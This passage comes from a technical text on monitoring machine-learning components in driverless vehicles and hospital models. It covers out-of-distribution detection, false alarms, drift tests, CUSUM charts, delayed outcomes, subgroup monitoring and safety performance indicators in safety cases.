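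On the verification data, however, the autoencoder multiplied the number of misses by 14. The construction worker accounted for 92 percent of the 2,762 added misses. YOLOv5 alone missed him in 54 images, and with the autoencoder the number rose to 2,600. Presumably his work clothes looked unlike anything the three adults in the training data wore. YOLOv5 detected him despite the unfamiliar clothes, but the autoencoder discarded thousands of these correct detections.

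All the added misses occurred within 50 metres, where SMIRK is allowed to miss at most 7 percent. It missed 3.2 percent overall, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement, including one to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. But each figure went through the same scenarios, so the construction worker should account for about a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images in that range. By this estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 9 percent of his images, which is over the limit. As with the lung patients on the ward, the average was acceptable even though the result for one group was much worse.

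The tests of the complete system did not expose this weakness. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random variations. SMIRK always braked for pedestrians and never for shapes, but in two of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios it braked and still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25. Even if SMIRK had failed to brake for him in 9 percent of runs, it would have had about a two in three chance of braking in all four.

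### Newer detectors under harder conditions

Geometric shapes on an empty simulated road are easy to detect as novel. On real roads, rain or low sun changes how familiar objects look, and a useful detector has to accept those objects while rejecting novel ones. Researchers call this full-spectrum detection (*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

Most detectors do badly at telling objects from unknown classes apart from familiar objects that look different from those in training. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods for this on variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 14 existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.69, and they wrongly accepted 79 to 98 percent of the images from unknown classes. The paper's own method reached 0.80 but still accepted 56 percent.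 *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also found that detectors based on the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5 when conditions such as the weather changed.

Its remedy is to update the detector's reference points from the incoming data, which raised the AUROC by at least 9 percentage points. But in a train or an aircraft, adapting the detector in service raises the same approval problem as adapting the model.

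Results are somewhat better for some driving data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tested detectors on a model that predicts vehicles' paths. For vehicles moving at unusual speeds, the paper's new method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the best alternative.

The ImageNet tests are hard by design, and a shuttle that drives the same route every day will meet milder changes than these. But a detector that rejects every cube in clear simulated daylight may still be useless in the first snow. Because conditions also change after release, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring of the detector's performance as well as the model's.

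### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are novel, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them and falsely flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 95 novel inputs and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 familiar ones, which makes 10,094 alarms. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.009,$$

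or less than 1 percent. At ten frames per second, the rate at which Borg and colleagues sampled SMIRK's camera, a million frames cover about 28 hours of driving, with an alarm every ten seconds on average. The usual threshold, which accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, would be worse still, with about 50,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one familiar input in 10,500 and still catch 95 percent of the novel ones.

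Such an alarm still raises the chance that the input is novel from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That is enough reason to store the image for the developers or slow down slightly, but not to make an emergency stop. If the alarms go to a person, that person may also learn to ignore them.

### Waiting for more than one frame

One remedy is to act only when the detector flags several frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance of the detector flagging three novel frames in a row would still be 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

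But successive frames show nearly the same scene. A strange reflection on a wet road is still there a tenth of a second later, and the detector will probably flag it again. If each false flag has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 percent, so the rule removes only about a third of the false flags.

SMIRK's results show how strongly such errors can cluster. YOLOv5 alone missed the pedestrian in 0.13 percent of the verification images where the pedestrian was within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did. These are misses by the object detector, but a monitor's false flags persist for the same reason.

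Waiting for two more frames at ten per second also adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a shuttle at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. Frames that are further apart give better confirmation because they have less in common, but they make the delay longer.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, propose monitoring a model's output over three timescales at once. A present-time monitor checks whether the current output is within its limits. A near-past monitor checks recent outputs for patterns, such as starting to oscillate, and a near-future monitor extrapolates the trend to warn before the output crosses a limit. They argue that persistent errors are more dangerous than a single wrong prediction, which rarely causes an accident because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single fault can.

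This is a good reason for a monitor to keep a memory of recent frames, but it holds only if the rest of the system can tolerate a single error. SMIRK cannot, because it never reconsiders a rejected object. Kaakai and Raffi report test results only for the present-time monitor because the other two were still in development.

### Blind spots that the monitor shares with the model

A more basic objection is that the monitor is often learned too, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only those aspects of an image that its training task requires, so if a new kind of object differs from known ones in some other aspect, its representation resembles those of known objects and the detector raises no alarm. For example, a model that learned to distinguish vehicles by their shape may have no feature for flashing lights.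 It would then treat an ambulance on call as an ordinary van, and so would a distance detector that uses the model's features.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a blind spot of this sort in detectors applied to medical images. They trained models to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign on images without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag images with ink on the skin. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector was 31.5 percent higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. One would expect black ink to be easier to detect, since it looks less like anything in the training images.

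They attribute this to the weighting by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Colour differences tend to fall along directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. They also changed the colours of objects in the images artificially to rule out the effect of other differences between the images. Most of the 40 detectors they tested performed significantly worse when the unfamiliar object did not resemble what the main model looks for.

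A separate network does not necessarily solve the problem. RealNVP, one of the affected detectors, does not use the main model. SMIRK's autoencoder is also separate from YOLOv5, but both were trained on data showing the same three adults. Ashmore and colleagues list as an open question how independent models can be if they learn from the same data.

The check on the ODD has the same problem when it depends on learned vision, for instance to recognise fog. The National Academies advise engineers to "surround" the domain with examples of every way to leave it, then choose a threshold that catches essentially all departures without too many false alarms. As with novelty, engineers can do this only for departures they have thought of.

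### Other sensors and simple rules

Kaakai and Raffi make it a design principle that the monitor and the model should share no dangerous failure. Giving the monitor a different kind of sensor is one way to get closer to this. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, so darkness and unusual clothes affect it much less than they affect a camera. If the camera and the radar each miss 1 percent of obstacles independently, both will miss the same obstacle in 1 case in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a power failure, also disables both 0.1 percent of the time, this rises to about 11 in 10,000, so the benefit depends mostly on how rare such shared causes are.

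The designers also have to use the second sensor well. When SMIRK's autoencoder rejects the construction worker, the radar has already detected an object on a collision course, but this detection cannot override the rejection. A shuttle could instead slow down when the two disagree. Some tasks have no second source to compare with, and Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

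Simple rules have no learned blind spots, and an assessor can read them. Kaakai and Raffi tested rules for brightness and blur on a model that inspects welds in a Renault car-parts factory. The engineers degraded images step by step until the model's performance collapsed, and set the limits there. LNE, a French testing institute, then tried the rules on 11,000 images. The rules caught 90 to 100 percent of the images with medium or strong degradation but also raised many false alarms. Rules can catch only the problems they were written for, so a brightness rule would not flag a man with a mattress. They are therefore a sound first layer but cannot replace a novelty detector in an open world.

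### Choosing a fallback

A third reply is to accept that the monitor will make mistakes and choose a fallback that makes them harmless. Ashmore and colleagues list several replacements for a rejected output: a fixed safe value, the last good output, or the result of conventional software. A person can also take over. On the ward, the fallback is the nurse's regular round, so a false alarm does little harm.

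For a road vehicle, a mild fallback such as slowing down makes sense even when most alarms are false, but emergency braking does not. A shuttle that braked hard every ten seconds would be unusable and would eventually cause a rear-end collision. SMIRK's fallback is to leave the braking to the driver. The 2021 design included a request for the driver to take over, but the camera check begins less than four seconds before a collision, which leaves little time for a driver who is not already watching the road. With no driver to brake, a shuttle using the same fallback would hit the pedestrian.

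Stopping is safe for a train or a shuttle in most places because a stationary vehicle needs no guidance. An aircraft needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying under control. Suppose the model that locates the runway in camera images fails on final approach. At 70 metres per second on the usual three-degree slope, the aircraft descends about 3.7 metres every second. If the alarm comes 60 metres above the ground, the crew have about 16 seconds to notice it, take over, and either land by sight or climb away for another attempt.

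The last good output helps little here, because after one second the aircraft is 70 metres closer to the runway. A fixed value is no better, because no single heading and descent rate suits a whole landing. The remaining fallbacks are the pilots and, if the airport and the aircraft have it, conventional landing guidance. In thick fog the pilots cannot land by sight, so they would have to climb away.

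The engineers therefore have to base the monitor's delay on how long the fallback takes. If the monitor waits five seconds to confirm a warning, the crew have 11 seconds left instead of 16. If it does not wait, it will raise more false alarms, and each one may lead to an unnecessary and risky climb close to the ground. A shuttle loses only a few seconds when it slows down for a false alarm, so its engineers can choose a much more sensitive threshold.

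## Detecting drift and falling accuracy across many cases

A runtime monitor checks one input at a time, so it can miss a change that appears only across many inputs. When the chest clinic closes, each new lung patient on the ward has readings much like those of the lung patients in the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector would flag few of them. The model's overall miss rate still rises from 13 to 25 percent. To detect the change, the hospital has to look at many cases together, for example by comparing this month's patients with last year's, or this month's error rate with the one in the safety case.

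### Changed inputs and changed answers

The closing of the clinic caused data drift, which a comparison of inputs can reveal. Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, can leave the inputs unchanged. If a new treatment halves the risk of deterioration without affecting the readings the model uses, patients whose readings once indicated a 30 percent risk now have a 15 percent risk. The readings have the same distribution as before, so no test of the inputs alone can detect the change, however many patients it covers.

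*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar case. A model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed would greatly overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. The paper classes this as a shift in the data, but if vaccination is not among the model's inputs, the relation between those inputs and the risk of death has changed.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams often test inputs as a stand-in for accuracy because they rarely have the correct answers while the system runs. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without correct answers gave a reliable signal. Some of the 22 inputs crossed the alarm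 threshold by chance before the drift began, and alerts did not become more frequent as the drift grew.

### Comparing two windows of data

An input test compares a reference window, such as the training data, with a live window of recent cases. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single numerical input. Take the patients' ages, and let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{live}}(x)$ be the shares of patients in each window who are aged $x$ or younger. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

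$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{live}}(x)\right|.$$

If 40 percent of the reference patients are 65 or younger but only 30 percent of the live ones, the gap at 65 is 0.10. $D$ is at least that large, and larger if the gap at some other age exceeds it. With $n$ and $m$ patients in the two windows, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level if

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

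The limit is 0.19 with 100 patients in each window and 0.019 with 10,000. A large hospital will therefore get an alarm when its patients' ages shift by two percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain such a shift, but the model may work just as well for the slightly older patients.

Kolla and colleagues tried to trace the decline of the veterans' risk score to its inputs. They found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including outpatient visits, telehealth use and blood pressure. They then retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or carried most weight, but its performance declined as much as before. A small change can also do harm. Subasri and colleagues found that the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26 after the number of just one blood test changed at a Toronto hospital.

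Testing many inputs for drift makes false alarms common. With 22 independent inputs, each tested at a 5 percent significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{22}$, or 68 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.23 percent for each. *AEGIS*, a scheme for overseeing medical AI that changes after release, uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with this correction and separates minor drift from drift that sets off an alarm. With the correction, a real shift has to be about 36 percent larger before the test detects it.

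Testing each variable separately also misses changes in how the variables combine. The ward might have as many old patients and as many patients with a fast pulse as before, but the two groups might now be mostly the same people. Subasri and colleagues therefore ran the patients' data through a classifier and compared the distribution of its outputs in the two windows. On artificial shifts, this worked better than the other combinations of methods they tried.

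A longer live window can detect smaller shifts, but it takes longer to fill and dilutes short events. Two windows of equal size need about 370 patients each for a gap of 0.10 to be significant, and about 1,480 each for a gap of 0.05. A ward that admits 25 patients a day would take 15 days to reach the first number and 59 days to reach the second. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period. With a 14-day window, close to the average hospital stay, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

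Short windows vary more by chance, and moving the window forward every day adds more tests. A daily test at the 5 percent level produces about 18 false alarms a year. Because successive windows share most of their patients, these alarms tend to come in runs that look like a real event.

### Adding up errors with a cumulative-sum chart

A hospital that knows the correct answers can track an AI system's errors directly. Factories do this kind of tracking with control charts, which plot a measurement over time against limits that define its normal range. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use these charts for medical AI. A chart of weekly error rates shows a sudden jump well but is slow to show a small, lasting rise, because each week's rate may stay within the limits.

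The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from all recent cases. Suppose a model had an error rate of $p_0 = 5$ percent when it was released, and the team wants an alarm if the rate rises to $p_1 = 10$ percent. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$, and after each case with a known answer the software updates it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} = 0.693 & \text{if the model was wrong,}\\[2mm] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} = -0.054 & \text{if it was right.}\end{cases}$$

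Each error adds 0.693 to the total because errors are twice as likely at the higher rate, while each correct answer subtracts only 0.054 because correct answers are only slightly less likely. Three errors in ten cases raise the total by $3 \times 0.693 - 7 \times 0.054 = 1.70$. The floor at zero prevents a long good run from hiding a later decline. The team gets an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold, here 5.

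While the error rate stays at 5 percent, the average change per case is $0.05 \times 0.693 - 0.95 \times 0.054 = -0.017$, so the total keeps falling back towards zero. At 10 percent, the average change is $0.10 \times 0.693 - 0.90 \times 0.054 = +0.021$, and the total reaches the alarm level of 5 after about 240 labelled cases on average. The floor makes the true average somewhat shorter. If the hospital learns the correct answer for only one case in ten, detection takes about 2,400 cases, which is two months for a model that assesses 40 patients a day.

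Lowering the threshold to 3 would cut the 240 cases to about 145, but at an error rate of 5 percent, false alarms would come roughly every 1,300 labelled cases instead of every 10,000. The chart is also slow to detect rises smaller than the one it was set up to find. If the error rate goes from 5 to 7 percent, the average change is still slightly negative, so the alarm may take a very long time. A team that considers 7 percent unsafe has to choose a smaller $p_1$ and accept a longer wait.

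*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses the same kind of chart to check whether predicted probabilities still match how often the events occur. The chart needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could use it to monitor a purchased model without access to the model's internals.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues charted model outputs without knowing the correct answers. Their software tests whether the odds of a positive finding on a chest X-ray have doubled or halved, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. They set each alarm threshold so that about 5 percent of 5,000 simulated runs of a stable system raised a false alarm. In a trial on past X-rays from one British hospital trust, the outputs of two commercial products stayed stable for most findings. An alarm would still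 need investigation, because a real rise in pneumonia also makes a model report more of it.

### When the correct answer comes late or never

How long a team waits for correct answers depends on the task. Banks can assume after several days that customers have reported any card fraud, whereas insurers may wait months or years to learn how a claim turned out, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested the effect of such delays on an alarm that went off when precision fell by more than 5 percent. With immediate answers, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. A one-week delay postponed it by several steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

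A hospital can shorten the wait by having experts review a sample of cases. For software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the images the software called normal. Any disease the software missed would be among these images, which nobody else reads. The method depends on a random selection and on accurate reviewers who haven't been influenced by the model's answer. It also takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one in 200 "normal" images shows a missed disease, a radiologist has to read 200 on average to find one.

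Another option is to use a proxy outcome, which is easier or quicker to observe than the true one. The ward could count transfers to intensive care instead of asking doctors to judge who deteriorated. This works as long as the proxy keeps the same relation to the true outcome. When intensive care is full, fewer patients go there, and correct alerts start to look false. Automated sepsis criteria have a similar weakness because they do not fully agree with doctors' reviews of the records, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* acknowledges.

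Agreement between clinicians and the model can serve as a proxy for accuracy without follow-up, but it can change even when the model does not. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each of two sites accept or reject the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one site and rose at the other. The products had not changed, so the rise probably came from the readers. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring platform, though this finding is not favorable to AI products.

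Software can also estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a widely used open-source method, confidence-based performance estimation, from the company NannyML. If the model gives one patient a 90 percent risk and alerts the nurse, the method counts the alert as 0.9 of a correct answer. If the model gives another patient a 20 percent risk and raises no alert, that counts as 0.8. The estimated accuracy for the two patients is the average, 85 percent.

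The method assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, and concept drift breaks this assumption. Suppose the ward model gives 100 patients a 60 percent risk and alerts the nurse to all of them. The method estimates that 60 alerts are correct, but with the new treatment only 30 patients deteriorate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that in such cases the estimates are typically too high. Data drift can also distort the estimates. If the ward model gives lung patients risks that are too low, the method's estimate becomes too optimistic when the ward has more of these patients.

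### Correct warnings that look false

Even prompt and complete records can be misleading, because people act on the model's output. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the ward, and 100 of them would deteriorate if nobody received an alert. The model alerts the nurses to 87 of these patients and misses 13. It also raises 113 false alarms, for a total of 200 alerts. The nurses act quickly, and their treatment prevents 48 of the 87 deteriorations.

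The hospital's records now contain only 52 deteriorations, 39 with an alert and 13 without. The measured miss rate is 13/52, or 25 percent, the same as after the chest clinic closed, although the model is as accurate as ever. The 48 patients whom the nurses saved count as false alarms, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 39/200, or 19.5 percent, instead of the true 87/200, or 43.5 percent. Both figures would improve if the nurses later stopped reading the alerts, because patients they would have saved would deteriorate and be counted as correct alerts.

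*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When a model's alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes the model catches) was off by about 40 percent of its true value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65 percent. A hospital that relied on these figures might replace a model that looked inaccurate only because its alerts led to treatment that saved lives.

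Withholding the model's output from randomly chosen patients would give an undistorted comparison. It could also put those patients at risk, and Ansari and colleagues think withholding the output becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the model. Tracking how many patients deteriorate overall avoids this risk but does not isolate the model's performance. An accurate model will not improve outcomes if nurses distrust it or have no effective treatment, and outcomes may improve simply because winter is over.

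Ansari and colleagues instead propose to calculate what would have happened without the alerts. Let $A$ stand for an alert, $D$ for an observed deterioration, and $C$ for the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the alerts caused. The true share of correct alerts is then

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{C}{P(A)}.$$

On the ward, $C = -48/1{,}000 = -0.048$ and $P(A) = 0.2$, so the result is $0.195 + 0.24 = 0.435$, as it should be. In practice the hospital does not know $C$ and has to estimate how well the treatment works from records in which sicker patients are more likely to receive it. Nobody can test whether such an estimate accounts for every relevant difference between patients. The method also covers only one prediction per patient or stay, so it would not fit a ward model that computes a new score every hour.

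The deterioration rate among patients without an alert needs no correction if alerts affect only the patients who trigger them. Of the 800 patients without an alert, 13 deteriorated, or 1.6 percent. This rate would roughly double after the clinic closed, so charting it would be a good choice for the ward. However, the assumption fails if nurses trust the alerts so much that they check the other patients less often.

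### Watching groups separately

A separate miss rate for lung patients would have revealed the ward model's weakness before the clinic closed. But a CUSUM chart with their 40 percent miss rate as its baseline would never raise an alarm, because the rate within the group did not change. Monitoring each group therefore requires a limit on how badly the model may perform, as well as a test for change.

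*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tried CUSUM charts on the gap in results between groups, with 0.1 as the limit. Nine of the 21 models and data sets it monitored set off an alarm almost immediately because their gaps were already too wide at release. Five set off an alarm seven to eight steps into a simulated shift, and the other seven never did. In one of these, the gap grew from 0.010 to nearly 0.13 but did not stay over the limit long enough to reach the alarm threshold.

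Small groups also take longer to monitor. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, collecting the 240 labelled cases from the earlier example takes 2,400 labelled patients, or 24,000 patients in total if the hospital labels one in ten. Charting ten groups separately produces about ten times as many false alarms as using one chart. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found short detection delays and few false alarms when it charted sensitivity under simulated changes in the patient population. But it used batches of 1,000 cases, and a single clinic would need a long time to collect that many from one small group.

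In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used the records of 1.7 million operations on US veterans to track how well models performed for different groups. They trained the models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. At the start, the pneumonia model's sensitivity was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men. Women had fewer than a tenth of the operations, so even with about 34,000 test cases, the true gap could have been anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

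The gaps between groups changed over the years. Davis and colleagues also ran versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population became less reliable. Recalibration sometimes restored a gap to its earlier size and sometimes widened it, so an alarm based on everyone's results is a poor guide to whether each group is safe. No surgeon used these research models, so the results do not include the effects of clinicians acting on predictions.

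### Models that declined in use

Most studies of drift have used research data sets instead of models running in hospitals, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* pointed out in 2022. In one well-known study of this kind, cited in *High Time for Pathology AI*, 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and data sets got worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this result does not show what share of tools in use will decline.

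*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) is a retrospective study of four models that a large healthcare organisation used unchanged for 18 to 24 months. Each model made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The study compared the models' AUROC and calibration before release with their results in the first six months of use and afterwards. The calibration slope shows how well predicted risks match real ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

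| Model | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before release, first six months, later | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

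The first two models lost calibration but still ranked patients almost as well as before. The deterioration model ended with a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of –0.36. If both come from one fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80 percent had an actual risk of about 65 percent, and those with a predicted risk of 5 percent had an actual risk of about 8 percent. A ward that alerts nurses above a fixed risk would be using the wrong cut-off, and a team that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. These results also weaken the case for estimating accuracy from a model's probabilities, since that method depends on calibration.

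The order was less clear for the scan model, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months. After three months, the slope had dropped by an average of 0.08 across the four models (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.11), while the AUROC had dropped by 0.01, which could have been due to chance. This suggests that a team could have detected the decline after about three months, but Kopanitsa analysed the records afterwards and did not run a live alarm.

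He also found that calibration worsened as more inputs were missing or late, for example when laboratory results were still pending at the time of the prediction. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly related to calibration. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting for outcomes, so the count is useful as a warning sign. It is weaker as evidence of the cause, because each model has only about two years of monthly figures, and any two quantities that change steadily over that time will appear related.

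Counting how often a model runs is simpler still. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic uses control charts, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and a weekly email of run counts to monitor 17 imaging algorithms it developed. The weekly count for one algorithm, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, fell to zero. Someone had changed the description attached to a series of images, so the routing software no longer sent them to the algorithm. A chart of errors would not have shown this, because there were no predictions to check.

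A model's performance can also decline before most of the visible changes in its inputs, as happened with the veterans' risk score. The share of flagged patients who were admitted or died fell from about 18.4 percent for the scores of December 2018 to 15.7 percent for those of December 2019, and to 14.3 percent a year later. Two thirds of the fall therefore appeared in outcomes from the 90 days up to March 2020, most of which came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals, although Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the pandemic. Most of the shifts in the inputs appeared only in the following year. An input test would probably have given little warning of the larger part of the decline, whereas a yearly check of outcomes could have revealed it in spring 2020.

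## Using operating data to update the safety case

When a control chart shows that a model is making more errors than it used to, somebody still has to judge whether the system is safe enough to keep running. The safety case should support that judgement because it connects every test result to a claim about safety, but it can do so only while it still describes the system in use. *AssuranceOps*, an article by the assurance company DNV, warns that teams often maintain safety cases by hand and update them only sporadically once a system is in operation. It recommends revisiting the case whenever the system changes or there is new evidence.

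### From a claim to its evidence

Take the claim that a driverless regional train detects people on the track within its ODD. Engineers cannot test it in this form, because every detector misses someone eventually. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, advises making the top claim precise. The engineers could do this with the target of the safe.trAIn project, so that the system may miss at most 1 percent of the people it encounters. They can then break the claim into three smaller claims and an assumption, for example:

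| Part of the argument | Evidence before release | Possible indicator in service |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 1 percent of the people in the test cases | Results from simulation and the test track | Share of people found by another sensor whom the model missed |
| The test cases resemble conditions on the line | Comparison with records of weather, light and clothing | Share of frames that the out-of-distribution detector flags |
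| The train runs the model that the engineers tested, and runs it fast enough | Signed software package, timing tests | Number of frames processed too late |
| Assumption: the cameras stay clean and aligned between inspections | Maintenance plan | Share of blurred frames |

The top claim depends on all four rows. The notation that Diemert uses also lets engineers write down an inference rule, which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Here the rule would be that a model that passes on cases like those on the line will also pass on the line. A reviewer could object that an average miss rate of 1 percent may hide a much higher rate for children.

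Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the claim a defeater affects, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the team has refuted or confirmed the defeater. An operator who applied this rule literally would have to stop all trains whenever a question about a camera lens was unresolved. The paper therefore recommends having a quick way to investigate doubts that arise after deployment, starting with the most significant.

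### Attaching an indicator to a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The term comes from UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products. When the quantity crosses its threshold, the operator has evidence against that claim. A measure such as punctuality is not an SPI because no safety claim depends on it.

Following earlier work, Diemert divides an indicator into measures, a metric, a threshold and a period of exposure. Suppose the train's fleet runs 10,000 hours a day and encounters a person on the track once a day. The measures are how many people the lidar (a laser distance sensor) detects and how many of them the camera model misses. The metric is the share missed, the threshold is 1 percent and the period of exposure is 30 days.

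With only 30 encounters, a single miss is a miss rate of 3.3 percent, which violates the SPI. Even a model that misses exactly 1 percent, as the claim allows, would violate it in $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26 percent, of 30-day periods. Diemert's version of an indicator can have several levels instead of one threshold. The operator could treat one miss as a warning and two as a danger. A model that misses 1 percent would reach the danger level in fewer than 4 percent of periods.

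The number of people struck by trains is a lagging indicator, because it changes only after someone has been hurt. A leading indicator, such as the number of people the train detects later than planned, can change before an accident.

Because each SPI belongs to a claim, anyone who sees it change can follow the argument upwards to find what else the change affects. If more frames are blurred, for instance, the assumption about clean cameras is in doubt, and so is the top claim, even though the model has not changed. Diemert contrasts this with dashboards that show many measurements but not why they matter.

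### Turning operating data into belief

A simple pass or fail cannot show that a claim has become slightly more doubtful. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead express confidence in a claim as an opinion with three parts. These are belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which always add up to one. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it,

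$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

The 2 is a conventional weight that keeps uncertainty high while observations are few. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply the formulas to a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, so $b = 2334/2442 = 0.956$, $d = 0.043$ and $u = 0.001$. They then added some uncertainty because they did not know enough about the quality of the test data.

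In operation, an SPI monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the model misses at least half of the cones within range. The ten results form an opinion $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$ on whether the SPI holds, which then updates the opinion $\omega_c$ on the claim:

$$\omega_c' = \neg\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes (\omega_c \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}}).$$

The operator $\oplus$ adds the new observations to those behind the claim. The sign $\neg$ swaps belief and disbelief, so $\neg\omega_{\text{SPI}}$ is an opinion that the SPI does not hold. The operator $\boxtimes$, from a paper on defeaters by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), uses that opinion to move part of the claim's belief to disbelief, leaving uncertainty unchanged. The amount moved is proportional to the belief in a violation. The simplest formula that fits this description moves a share $d_{\text{SPI}}$ of the claim's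 belief.

Suppose the evidence for the claim about people on the track so far amounts to 17 observations for it and one against. The next three windows then change the opinion as follows:

| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Ten frames without a violation | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Ten frames with three violations, observations added | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
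| Same ten frames, after the penalty | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Ten frames without a violation | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The window with three violations has a disbelief of 3/12, so a quarter of the 0.85 moves to disbelief. Belief returns to 0.90 after 11 windows without a violation.

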